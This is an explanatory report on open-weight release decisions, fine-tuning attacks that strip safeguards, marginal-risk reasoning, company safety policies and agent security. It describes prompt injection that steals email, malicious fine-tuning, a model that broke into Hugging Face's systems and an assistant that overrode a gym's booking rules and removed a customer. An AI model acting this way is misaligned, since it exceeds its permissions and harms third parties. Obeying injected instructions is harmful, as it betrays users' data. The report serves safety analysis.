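Defences against harmful training have performed poorly so far. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other teams attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred training steps. One reason is that designers tend to train against a narrow range of attacks, and anyone with the weights can try others. Defences that last longer usually damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Some researchers have instead tried teaching models false information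 about dangerous procedures, but the models don't reliably apply it to new questions.

These defences might still deter casual users. But if most of the harm comes from people willing to spend an afternoon on an attack, r in the break-even formula is close to zero. Casper says he is excited about possible progress, but that the field currently needs "resuscitating".

Built-in safeguards are fragile, so a developer who tests only the model it plans to publish learns little about what people will do with it. Testers can instead modify the model first, removing its safeguards and training it on dangerous material, and then measure what it can do. UK AISI ranks this kind of full-access audit and data filtering as the two most important precautions. Of the ten developers that Casper and colleagues checked, only OpenAI reported doing such an audit.

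There is no agreed set of attacks for such tests, and a model that withstands one attack may fail against another. Casper and colleagues also worry that developers could pass poor tests with superficial safeguards, much as cigarette makers lowered their tar readings by putting holes in the filter. Testing makes a model safer only if the developer will act on a bad result. If it has already promised the weights by a certain date, the audit will only document the risk. Advising a developer to let an audit stop a release means advising it not to go ahead if the model fails.

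### Staged access and tracing

With staged access, a developer offers the model to a small group or through its own service before publishing the weights. The developer can see how people use the model and change its plans while it still controls access.

Delaying the release of weights for safety testing may achieve little, as GLM-5.3 shows. Z.ai announced the model in August 2026 and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company thought the model's hacking skills called for safety testing first. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, with the safeguards that Fasano and colleagues found easy to bypass.

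Two weeks may be enough to notice an unexpected problem, but it isn't long enough for defenders to find flaws across the world's software, write fixes and get people to install them. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months before a comparable open model arrived, and they used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Staging helps most when the stages are long or when a developer might stop at one of them.

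Engineers have proposed some compromises between open and closed release. A developer could publish most of a model and keep a few of its layers on a private server, so that nobody could run the model without permission. But attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part, and exchanging data with the server for every word makes the model slow. A developer could also publish a model in encrypted form, but current methods can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

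Researchers can trace a model after its release, either through an identifying mark hidden in its weights or by comparing two models to see whether one descends from the other. UK AISI likens this to fingerprinting, since a careful criminal can avoid leaving fingerprints but many don't. The marks often disappear when people compress, merge or retrain models, and working out how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons. Tracing could still help answer questions that the other precautions don't, such as how often people misuse a particular model and whether a safeguard made any difference.

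### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, provides unusually clear evidence of what filtering achieved in practice. The company launched it on its own service in October 2026 and promised to release the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that they were on Hugging Face by November 5.

The model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising as Moonshot trained it further. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the data for a middle stage of training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks, then compared the result with a version trained with nothing removed.

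The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives scores for two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
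| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered build | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Filtering lowered the score from 90.5% to 81.0%, so the released model solves about a tenth fewer tasks than the unfiltered build. It still solves nearly two and a half times as many tasks as K3 did, because Moonshot trained it much more. Filtering reduced the increase over K3 by about a sixth, from 57 percentage points to 48.

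Differences in ability are harder to see when scores are close to 100%, so filtering may have worked somewhat better than the drop from 90.5% to 81.0% suggests. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a model that solved 90.5% of tasks within three attempts would succeed on 54% of single attempts, and one that solved 81.0% would succeed on 43%. On that measure, filtering removed about a fifth of the model's ability. But real attackers can usually try more than three times, and each further attempt narrows the gap.

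If the harm from a release were proportional to the original score, r would be about 10%, and 12% more releases of the same kind would be enough to cancel the benefit. This figure is only illustrative, because nobody knows how scores on such a test relate to actual harm.

The test is also Moonshot's own and unpublished. Outsiders can now run the released model, but they cannot repeat the comparison without the unfiltered build. Moonshot's tasks also seem fairly easy, because K3 ran code of its choice in a third of them, yet UK AISI and CAISI found that it could not do so for any of the 41 flaws in V8. A score of 81% on Moonshot's test is therefore weak evidence of how K3.1 Pro would do against a well-protected browser.

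The most important gap in Moonshot's figures is that they cover only the model as released. Someone who downloads it could train it on security material, and the scores don't show how quickly that would restore the missing 9.5 points. Recovery may be quick. The model kept its general coding skill, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with further training, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues got their strong results by filtering from the beginning of training, and for a subject that is easier to separate from others.

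Moonshot justified the release by saying that it aims not to publish weights that would push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. According to Maier, the company also stated that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This limit is more than most developers have offered, but it rises whenever closed models improve, and closed models come with monitoring and filters that a downloaded model lacks. By a marginal-risk test, which counts only the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models, K3.1 Pro may add little, since DeepSeek's open model scored higher.

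Whether filtering reduced total harm depends on what Moonshot would have done without it. If Moonshot would have published the unfiltered build, as a committed developer would, filtering replaced it with a slightly less dangerous one. This is plausible because Moonshot released K3 with safeguards that did not stop hacking. But if the unfiltered build would have broken Moonshot's own rule, filtering may have allowed the release to go ahead. In that case, a model that solves 81% of the tasks should be compared with no new model. Moonshot has not disclosed which of these applies.

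### Is open release inevitable?

If developers will release open-weight models anyway, the number of acts in the formula is fixed, so any precaution that reduces harm per act reduces total harm. People on several sides of the debate talk as if this were true.

The full title of Casper's talk calls powerful open-weight models "Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable". Casper argues that they are wonderful because they spread power and allow a great deal of safety research, and terrible because they spread permanently and escape oversight. Casper supports "inevitable" with a trend, the appearance of a powerful new open model every few weeks since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. Knight (2026), in *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*, quotes Lambert on "inevitable proliferation".

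Some defenders of openness argue that criminals will get open models whatever the law requires, so law-abiding people should have them too, to defend themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* sums up this view with the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed an open letter in July 2026 supporting open weights.

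Other arguments for openness don't depend on inevitability. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), thinks the clearest is that open models prevent a mass concentration of power. If only a few companies control the best AI, everyone else depends on their prices, rules and judgement. Critics of restrictions add that safety rules could entrench those companies. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

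Open release also helps safety research. Studying a model's internals requires its weights, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers examine a system close to the frontier. UK AISI uses open models for some of its own work. This is a strong argument for releasing models that pose little danger, but a weaker one for releasing the most dangerous models. Developers can give researchers access to those weights without publishing them, although the researchers then depend on the developer's permission.

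In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei opposed the ban, arguing that it would do nothing about misuse because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also rejects the assumption that openness helps defenders most, and wants governments to require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

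Amodei's main example against the open letter is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and distribute. If so, giving everyone the same model would help attackers more than defenders. The balance is less clear in cybersecurity, because a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it. But many organisations install fixes slowly, and attackers can exploit the flaw in any organisation that hasn't installed the fix.

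The claim that release is inevitable combines two predictions. The first is that some company will eventually publish a model with a given ability, and past releases support it. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The second is that a particular company will publish a particular model on a particular date, which is a decision the company can change.

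Delaying an open-weight release is useful even if the delay is temporary. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and each extra month gives them longer to use the better closed models to find and fix flaws. Very few companies can train an open model as capable as K3 or GLM-5.3, so one company holding back could extend that time. The extension would probably be short, since a rival might catch up within a few months. The case for advising a company not to release is stronger when rivals are far behind or when several companies might hold back together.

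Governments could also make release less likely. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate to prevent biological weapons because it is in China's own interest. In October 2026, about a week before Moonshot announced its filtering, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. AsiaOne reports that the draft was still open for comment. If China applies such rules to published weights, Moonshot and Z.ai may not be able to assume they can release their next models.

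## Release decisions that depend on what competitors have done

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it pointed out that closed models with stronger abilities had already been public for months. Developers often defend a release by arguing that the dangerous ability is already available, or soon will be, so one more model changes little. Harm reduction also starts from the premise that the risky practice will happen anyway, but here the developer applies that premise to its own decision. Unlike an outside adviser, a developer who wants to release has an interest in believing it.

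### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave an early statement of marginal risk for open models in 2024. If R(B) is the expected harm in a world that contains the set of models and tools B, the marginal risk of releasing a model m is

R(B with m added) − R(B)

The set B is the baseline. Absolute risk is all the harm people could do with the model, including harm they could have done with something else.

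The idea is sensible. Withholding a model does little good if anyone can download an equally dangerous one. But a developer can often get the answer it wants by choosing the baseline. Suppose some scale of dangerous ability gives a new open model a score of 32:

| Baseline | Score | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Best models of 2023 | 10 | 22 |
| Best open model today | 30 | 2 |
| Open model that a rival may release next month | 35 | Nothing |
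| Best closed model today | 40 | Nothing |

Closed models belong in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get them to help. A rival's future model is a worse choice, because the developer has to forecast what the rival will do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The risks from a model that anyone can already download are unavoidable, but those from a model that a rival could still decide not to release are not.

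### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) called this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

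They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system or cracks a code to find hidden text.

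The baseline consisted of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get out of the public version by tricking it.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the maliciously trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average across those tests, gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

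gpt-oss remained worse than o3 at hacking, and neither could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges if given 367 attempts at each. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but someone would probably notice them on a live system.

The biology results depended on the baseline. Compared with o3, gpt-oss added almost nothing, but it added a little compared with models that people could already download. Wallace and colleagues therefore concluded that the release might make a small contribution to biological risk without significantly advancing the frontier. The comparison with open models is more relevant because OpenAI could still monitor people who used o3.

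However, the study probably overstates the difference between gpt-oss and rival models, because the researchers did not maliciously fine-tune the rivals, although a real attacker could. This made the study stricter on gpt-oss than it needed to be.

OpenAI also applied an absolute test, so its decision did not rest on marginal risk alone. Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, an internal advisory group concluded that the model did not reach "High" in biology or hacking even after malicious fine-tuning. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the methods but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

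### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

The AI company Thinking Machines released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026. The company explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that neither Inkling nor its smaller version, Inkling-Small, was among the most capable models, so it mainly considered whether releasing them would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed.

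| Tester | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Weapons and hacking ability, general misuse, and harmful text, image and audio prompts across 17 languages |
| Scale AI | Violations of the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and hacking |
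| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

The company's own results were in line with those of other open models. The four outside organisations found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what those models already allowed. Where they compared safeguards, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the weapons and hacking tests. The fine-tuned versions were also comparable to existing open models, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

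Thinking Machines' assessment is broader than OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss in some ways, especially in its use of outside testers. Its fine-tuning study seems narrower, because Thinking Machines describes training its models to stop refusing, while Wallace and colleagues also trained theirs to be better at biology and hacking. Thinking Machines reports conclusions but no scores, so readers can't tell how close Inkling came to exceeding the baseline.

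Thinking Machines accepts that finding no new dangerous ability is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangers more accessible. But it has not yet specified what evidence would make it stop a release, and it plans to publish a more detailed framework.

The baseline had also changed since OpenAI's study. In August 2025 gpt-oss was the new model OpenAI was examining, but by July 2026 it was part of the baseline, along with many stronger open-weight models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other existing open models in the final phase of training Inkling. So a release can make the next model easier to build and also make it look less risky by comparison.

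### How small increases add up

Wallace and colleagues warned developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could raise abilities to a dangerous level without a clear jump in any one of them.

Suppose a rule permits any release that adds no more than 5% to the risk that existed before it. If twenty releases each add exactly 5%, total risk becomes

1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

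times what it was at the start, and every release passed. The twentieth adds about two and a half times as much risk as the first, because each 5% applies to a larger total.

| Increase per release | Risk after 10 releases | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 5% | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 7.0 times |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 6.7 times | 45 times |

Tests may not even detect steps of this size. Some of the scores in the gpt-oss study had confidence intervals several percentage points wide. A developer that asks only whether its model is significantly more dangerous than existing ones could approve a long run of small increases without noticing any of them.

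The calculation assumes that risks accumulate, which is not always true. Twenty models of equal ability are not twenty times as dangerous as one, because an attacker needs only one. Defences also improve, and if defenders cut the risk by 5% between releases, it will be slightly lower after twenty releases than at the start. Thinking Machines relies partly on defences improving when it argues that a model too risky to release today may become safer to release later. But comparing a model with others does not show whether defences have kept up.

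One remedy is to fix the baseline at a certain date, as Anthropic does in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold concerns whether a model could replace a scarce expert whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit, and a footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". That comparison stays the same however many models other companies release. But almost every capable model will eventually exceed a fixed baseline, including models that add nothing to what people can already download.

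A cumulative cap would instead limit the total increase. If the cap were 50% above the starting level, eight of the 5% releases would pass and the ninth would fail. Someone would have to keep count across all developers and decide which of them could use the remaining allowance. Developers might hurry to release their models before the allowance ran out. No single company can run a cumulative cap for the whole industry, though it can adopt a fixed baseline for itself.

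### What company safety policies allow

Some developers also let their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed and to publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to find that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

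Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when the framework came out. The conditions are real constraints, and public acknowledgement is especially useful because it lets outsiders dispute the decision. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. The condition about overall risk also considers only the risk that each adjustment adds, so a series of adjustments could each meet it and still add up to a large increase in risk.

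OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 announcement and explained that its Astra model was the first to reach "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. In that case OpenAI tightened its requirements.

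Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. Google DeepMind summarises one of the framework's aims as preparing plans to "ensure severe risks are mitigated" when Google's own models reach certain capability levels. That aim doesn't settle how Google would respond if a rival released a comparable model without safeguards.

Anthropic went furthest in changing its policy. Under earlier versions, it had promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version, which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic explains in the current text that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

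Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The version in force from July 8, 2026 contains these commitments about competitors, which mostly concern models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

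- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary.
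- If a competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though not necessarily by delaying.

These commitments do not require Anthropic to delay if a careless rival catches up, which is when a company under competitive pressure would most want to lower its standards. Some of Anthropic's promises apply regardless of what competitors do, such as maintaining its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments do not cover, but it does not promise to.

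The revision added some checks. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it decides to proceed partly because rivals pose similar risks, the report must compare its models and precautions with theirs and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, points out that the reports cover overall as well as marginal risk, so Anthropic can use them to signal that the industry as a whole has become too dangerous.

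Publishing a conditional promise is more honest than making an unconditional one and abandoning it under pressure. But with a conditional promise, competitors can no longer count on Anthropic to stop at a certain level of risk. A firm promise by one company might have made it easier for another to stop too.

### If only one company refuses

The usual reply to these criticisms is that a company may achieve nothing by being the only one to refuse. If it withholds a model and a rival publishes an equivalent a few weeks later, the same attackers get the same abilities. The company that refused has lost customers and possibly influence over regulation. If those customers move to a more careless developer, total harm may rise.

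How much harm a developer prevents by refusing to release a model depends on how likely a rival is to release an equivalent, and how soon. Suppose an open model would cause harm at a steady rate for 24 months before better models made it irrelevant. If a rival is certain to release an equivalent one month later, refusing prevents only about 4% of the harm. If there is instead a 90% chance that the rival does so after three months and a 10% chance that nobody does, refusing prevents an average of 5.1 months of harm (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 24), or about 21% of the total. Even a developer who is fairly sure that a rival will follow can therefore prevent a substantial share of the harm by refusing.

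Two rival companies may each go ahead because they expect the other to, and each will then be proved right. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so a promise to hold back needs outside enforcement.

The companies may instead face what game theorists call an assurance problem, in which each would rather slow down if it were confident that the others would too. Reliable information about rivals could then be enough to get them to slow down. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors makes sense under this interpretation. So does a proposal by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who told Fortune (2026) that AI needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions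 to slow down.

Some evidence suggests that the companies would consider slowing down rather than racing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had paused its own training after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. He also said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. Several OpenAI researchers signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown. But a pause after a serious security breach is weaker evidence than one chosen in advance, because the company may have had to stop to fix the problem.

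### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic provided a better test on November 30, 2026, when Dario Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that pretraining would not start until at least January. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No safety incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

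The delay is evidence against the idea that competition leaves a company no choice. Anthropic delayed without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and its commitments about competitors did not obviously require it to. But it continued its other research, so the delay was a smaller sacrifice than a full pause and also less effective.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time the delay would gain. A model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group Lifland belongs to, predicts that postponing pretraining by six weeks without stopping research would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

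Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more if it stays in place as AI takes over more AI research. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.

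These figures support the reply that one company can do little to slow AI development, at least with measures this mild. They do not measure the benefit Amodei gave as the reason for the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model better aligned or harder to steal, it reduces harm per act even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay. It will be hard to judge whether Anthropic has done so until the company describes the improvements or outside evaluators examine them.

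Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether to pause AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland wants American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Both positions depend on what a competitor will do, but Amodei treats China's ambitions mainly as a reason not to stop, while Lifland thinks an American pause might change them.

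## Safety rules for autonomous agents

A few executives can decide to delay training a model, as Anthropic's did in November 2026. Once a company sells a model as an agent, safety also depends on the agent's users, who decide which files and accounts it can use and whether it has to ask before acting. Some researchers think developers should not build the most autonomous agents. Most official advice instead explains how to run agents with less risk, and some companies have built precautions into their default settings.

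### Permissions and prompt injection

An agent can do damage only through the access it has. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies co-wrote, illustrates this with a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's minor tools can alter contracts and approve payments. The company's logs look normal because the agent has permission to do both.

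Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that was asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it, harming someone who had not chosen to take any risk with an AI agent.

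Many agents read emails, web pages and other text written by strangers. A language model receives this text in much the same form as its user's instructions, and may confuse the two. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. A successful attacker could steal private data the agent can access, or profit by making it send messages or payments.

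### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, gave abstinence advice about one kind of agent. They sorted AI systems into five levels. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels the model chooses between paths, then selects tools, then controls a task with many steps. At the top it writes and runs new code, which they call full autonomy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

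1. The more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. An agent that can freely write and run code could override the limits that humans set for it.
3. The resulting harms could include deaths, and developers cannot foresee all of them.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify these harms, and agents under some human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.
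5. So developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

To support the first premise, Mitchell and colleagues considered how more autonomy would affect each of a list of values. They concluded that risks to privacy, safety and security increase with autonomy, while for efficiency both the benefits and the risks grow. They based these conclusions on reasoning rather than measurement, and they didn't separate autonomy from access. An agent that writes its own code is at the top level of autonomy, but it can do little damage inside a sealed test environment. An agent two levels lower, which only selects from a fixed set of tools, could empty a bank account if one of the tools makes payments. The premise is much more plausible when applied to agents with the same permissions.

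The second premise depends on what counts as full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues define it in the text as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels requires only that the model create and run new code. Ordinary coding agents already do that, so under the table's definition the advice would rule out products that many people use. The stricter definition in the text covers only agents without effective limits, which few companies would admit to building. The danger is real, since an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face after Mitchell and colleagues wrote their paper there.

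Supporters of artificial general intelligence dispute the fourth premise. They expect it to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that humans should keep some control over it anyway. That reply is convincing if human control works and has few drawbacks. As an example of it working, they give a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. Unlike those people, a programmer approving an agent's hundredth command of the day often doesn't know what is at stake and has no independent information to check.

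### Advice on running agents

Mitchell and colleagues accept less autonomous agents and recommend reliable ways to override them. Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI had already given conditional advice of this kind in 2023, about a year before companies began to market agents widely. Their proposed practices for governing agents included requiring human approval for some actions and making agents easy to interrupt. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), written for companies that use agents across their business, warns that a valid login may let an agent into a system without determining what it may do there.

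Government advice is stricter. The five-country guidance of May 2026 recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests that organisations consider dropping a low-value task instead of automating it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security kept the limit to low-risk tasks when it revised its edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in September.

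In May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The NCSC issued interim advice in August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that organisations should first ask how much autonomy they need, then run riskier agents in a sandbox (an environment sealed off from other systems), give them only short-lived logins where possible, and make sure someone can stop them immediately.

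NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers what to do after an agent has exceeded its instructions. The three American agencies recommend shutting down the unwanted activity and strengthening containment before restarting the agent. Their ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

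The official advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is hard to reconcile with how people want to use them. An ordinary inbox contains bank letters, medical appointments and password reset links, so anyone who connects an agent to it has already gone against that advice and needs to know what to do next.

### The Rule of Two for an email assistant

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is meant for developers who build agents of this sort. Meta calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness" of language models. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse it, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these three properties in any one session:

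- it processes input from untrustworthy sources;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's main example is an assistant that summarises new emails, searches old ones and sends replies. A spam email might contain hidden instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. This attack works only if the assistant has all three properties, so removing any one of them stops it.

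| What the developer restricts | What the assistant can still do | Why the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Search the inbox and send replies, but process new mail only from trusted senders | The spam never reaches the model |
| Private data | Read strangers' emails and send messages in a test environment | There is nothing private to steal |
| Outside communication | Read everything and draft replies, but send them only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked them | The assistant cannot send the stolen messages to the attacker by itself |

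Most people would accept an email assistant only with the last of these restrictions. An assistant that ignores mail from strangers misses much of the mail its user wants help with, and one without access to the inbox is useful mainly for testing. Limiting what the assistant can send keeps it mostly useful and protects the user even if the model follows the hidden instructions. The attacker could still make it produce a false summary, which Meta treats as less serious.

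Some users will want an assistant with all three properties, for example so that it can answer strangers' questions from old emails while the user sleeps. Meta says such an agent should not run autonomously, so a person has to approve its actions or the developer has to find another reliable way to check them. A developer can sometimes split up the work instead. For example, an agent could search the internet first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

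When an assistant has all three properties, its safety depends on the person who approves its actions. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly, and that human approval fits poorly with agents that work in the background. The rule also does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. The gym case involved no attacker, so a ban on untrustworthy input would not have saved the other customer's place.

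### Approval fatigue and Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before running any command or changing any file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Users could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, which is safe but takes work to set up, or by switching the prompts off, which Anthropic considered unsafe in most situations. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, which *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presents as a safer alternative to switching the prompts off.

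In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits the current project without asking for permission. A second AI model checks riskier actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If the checker blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

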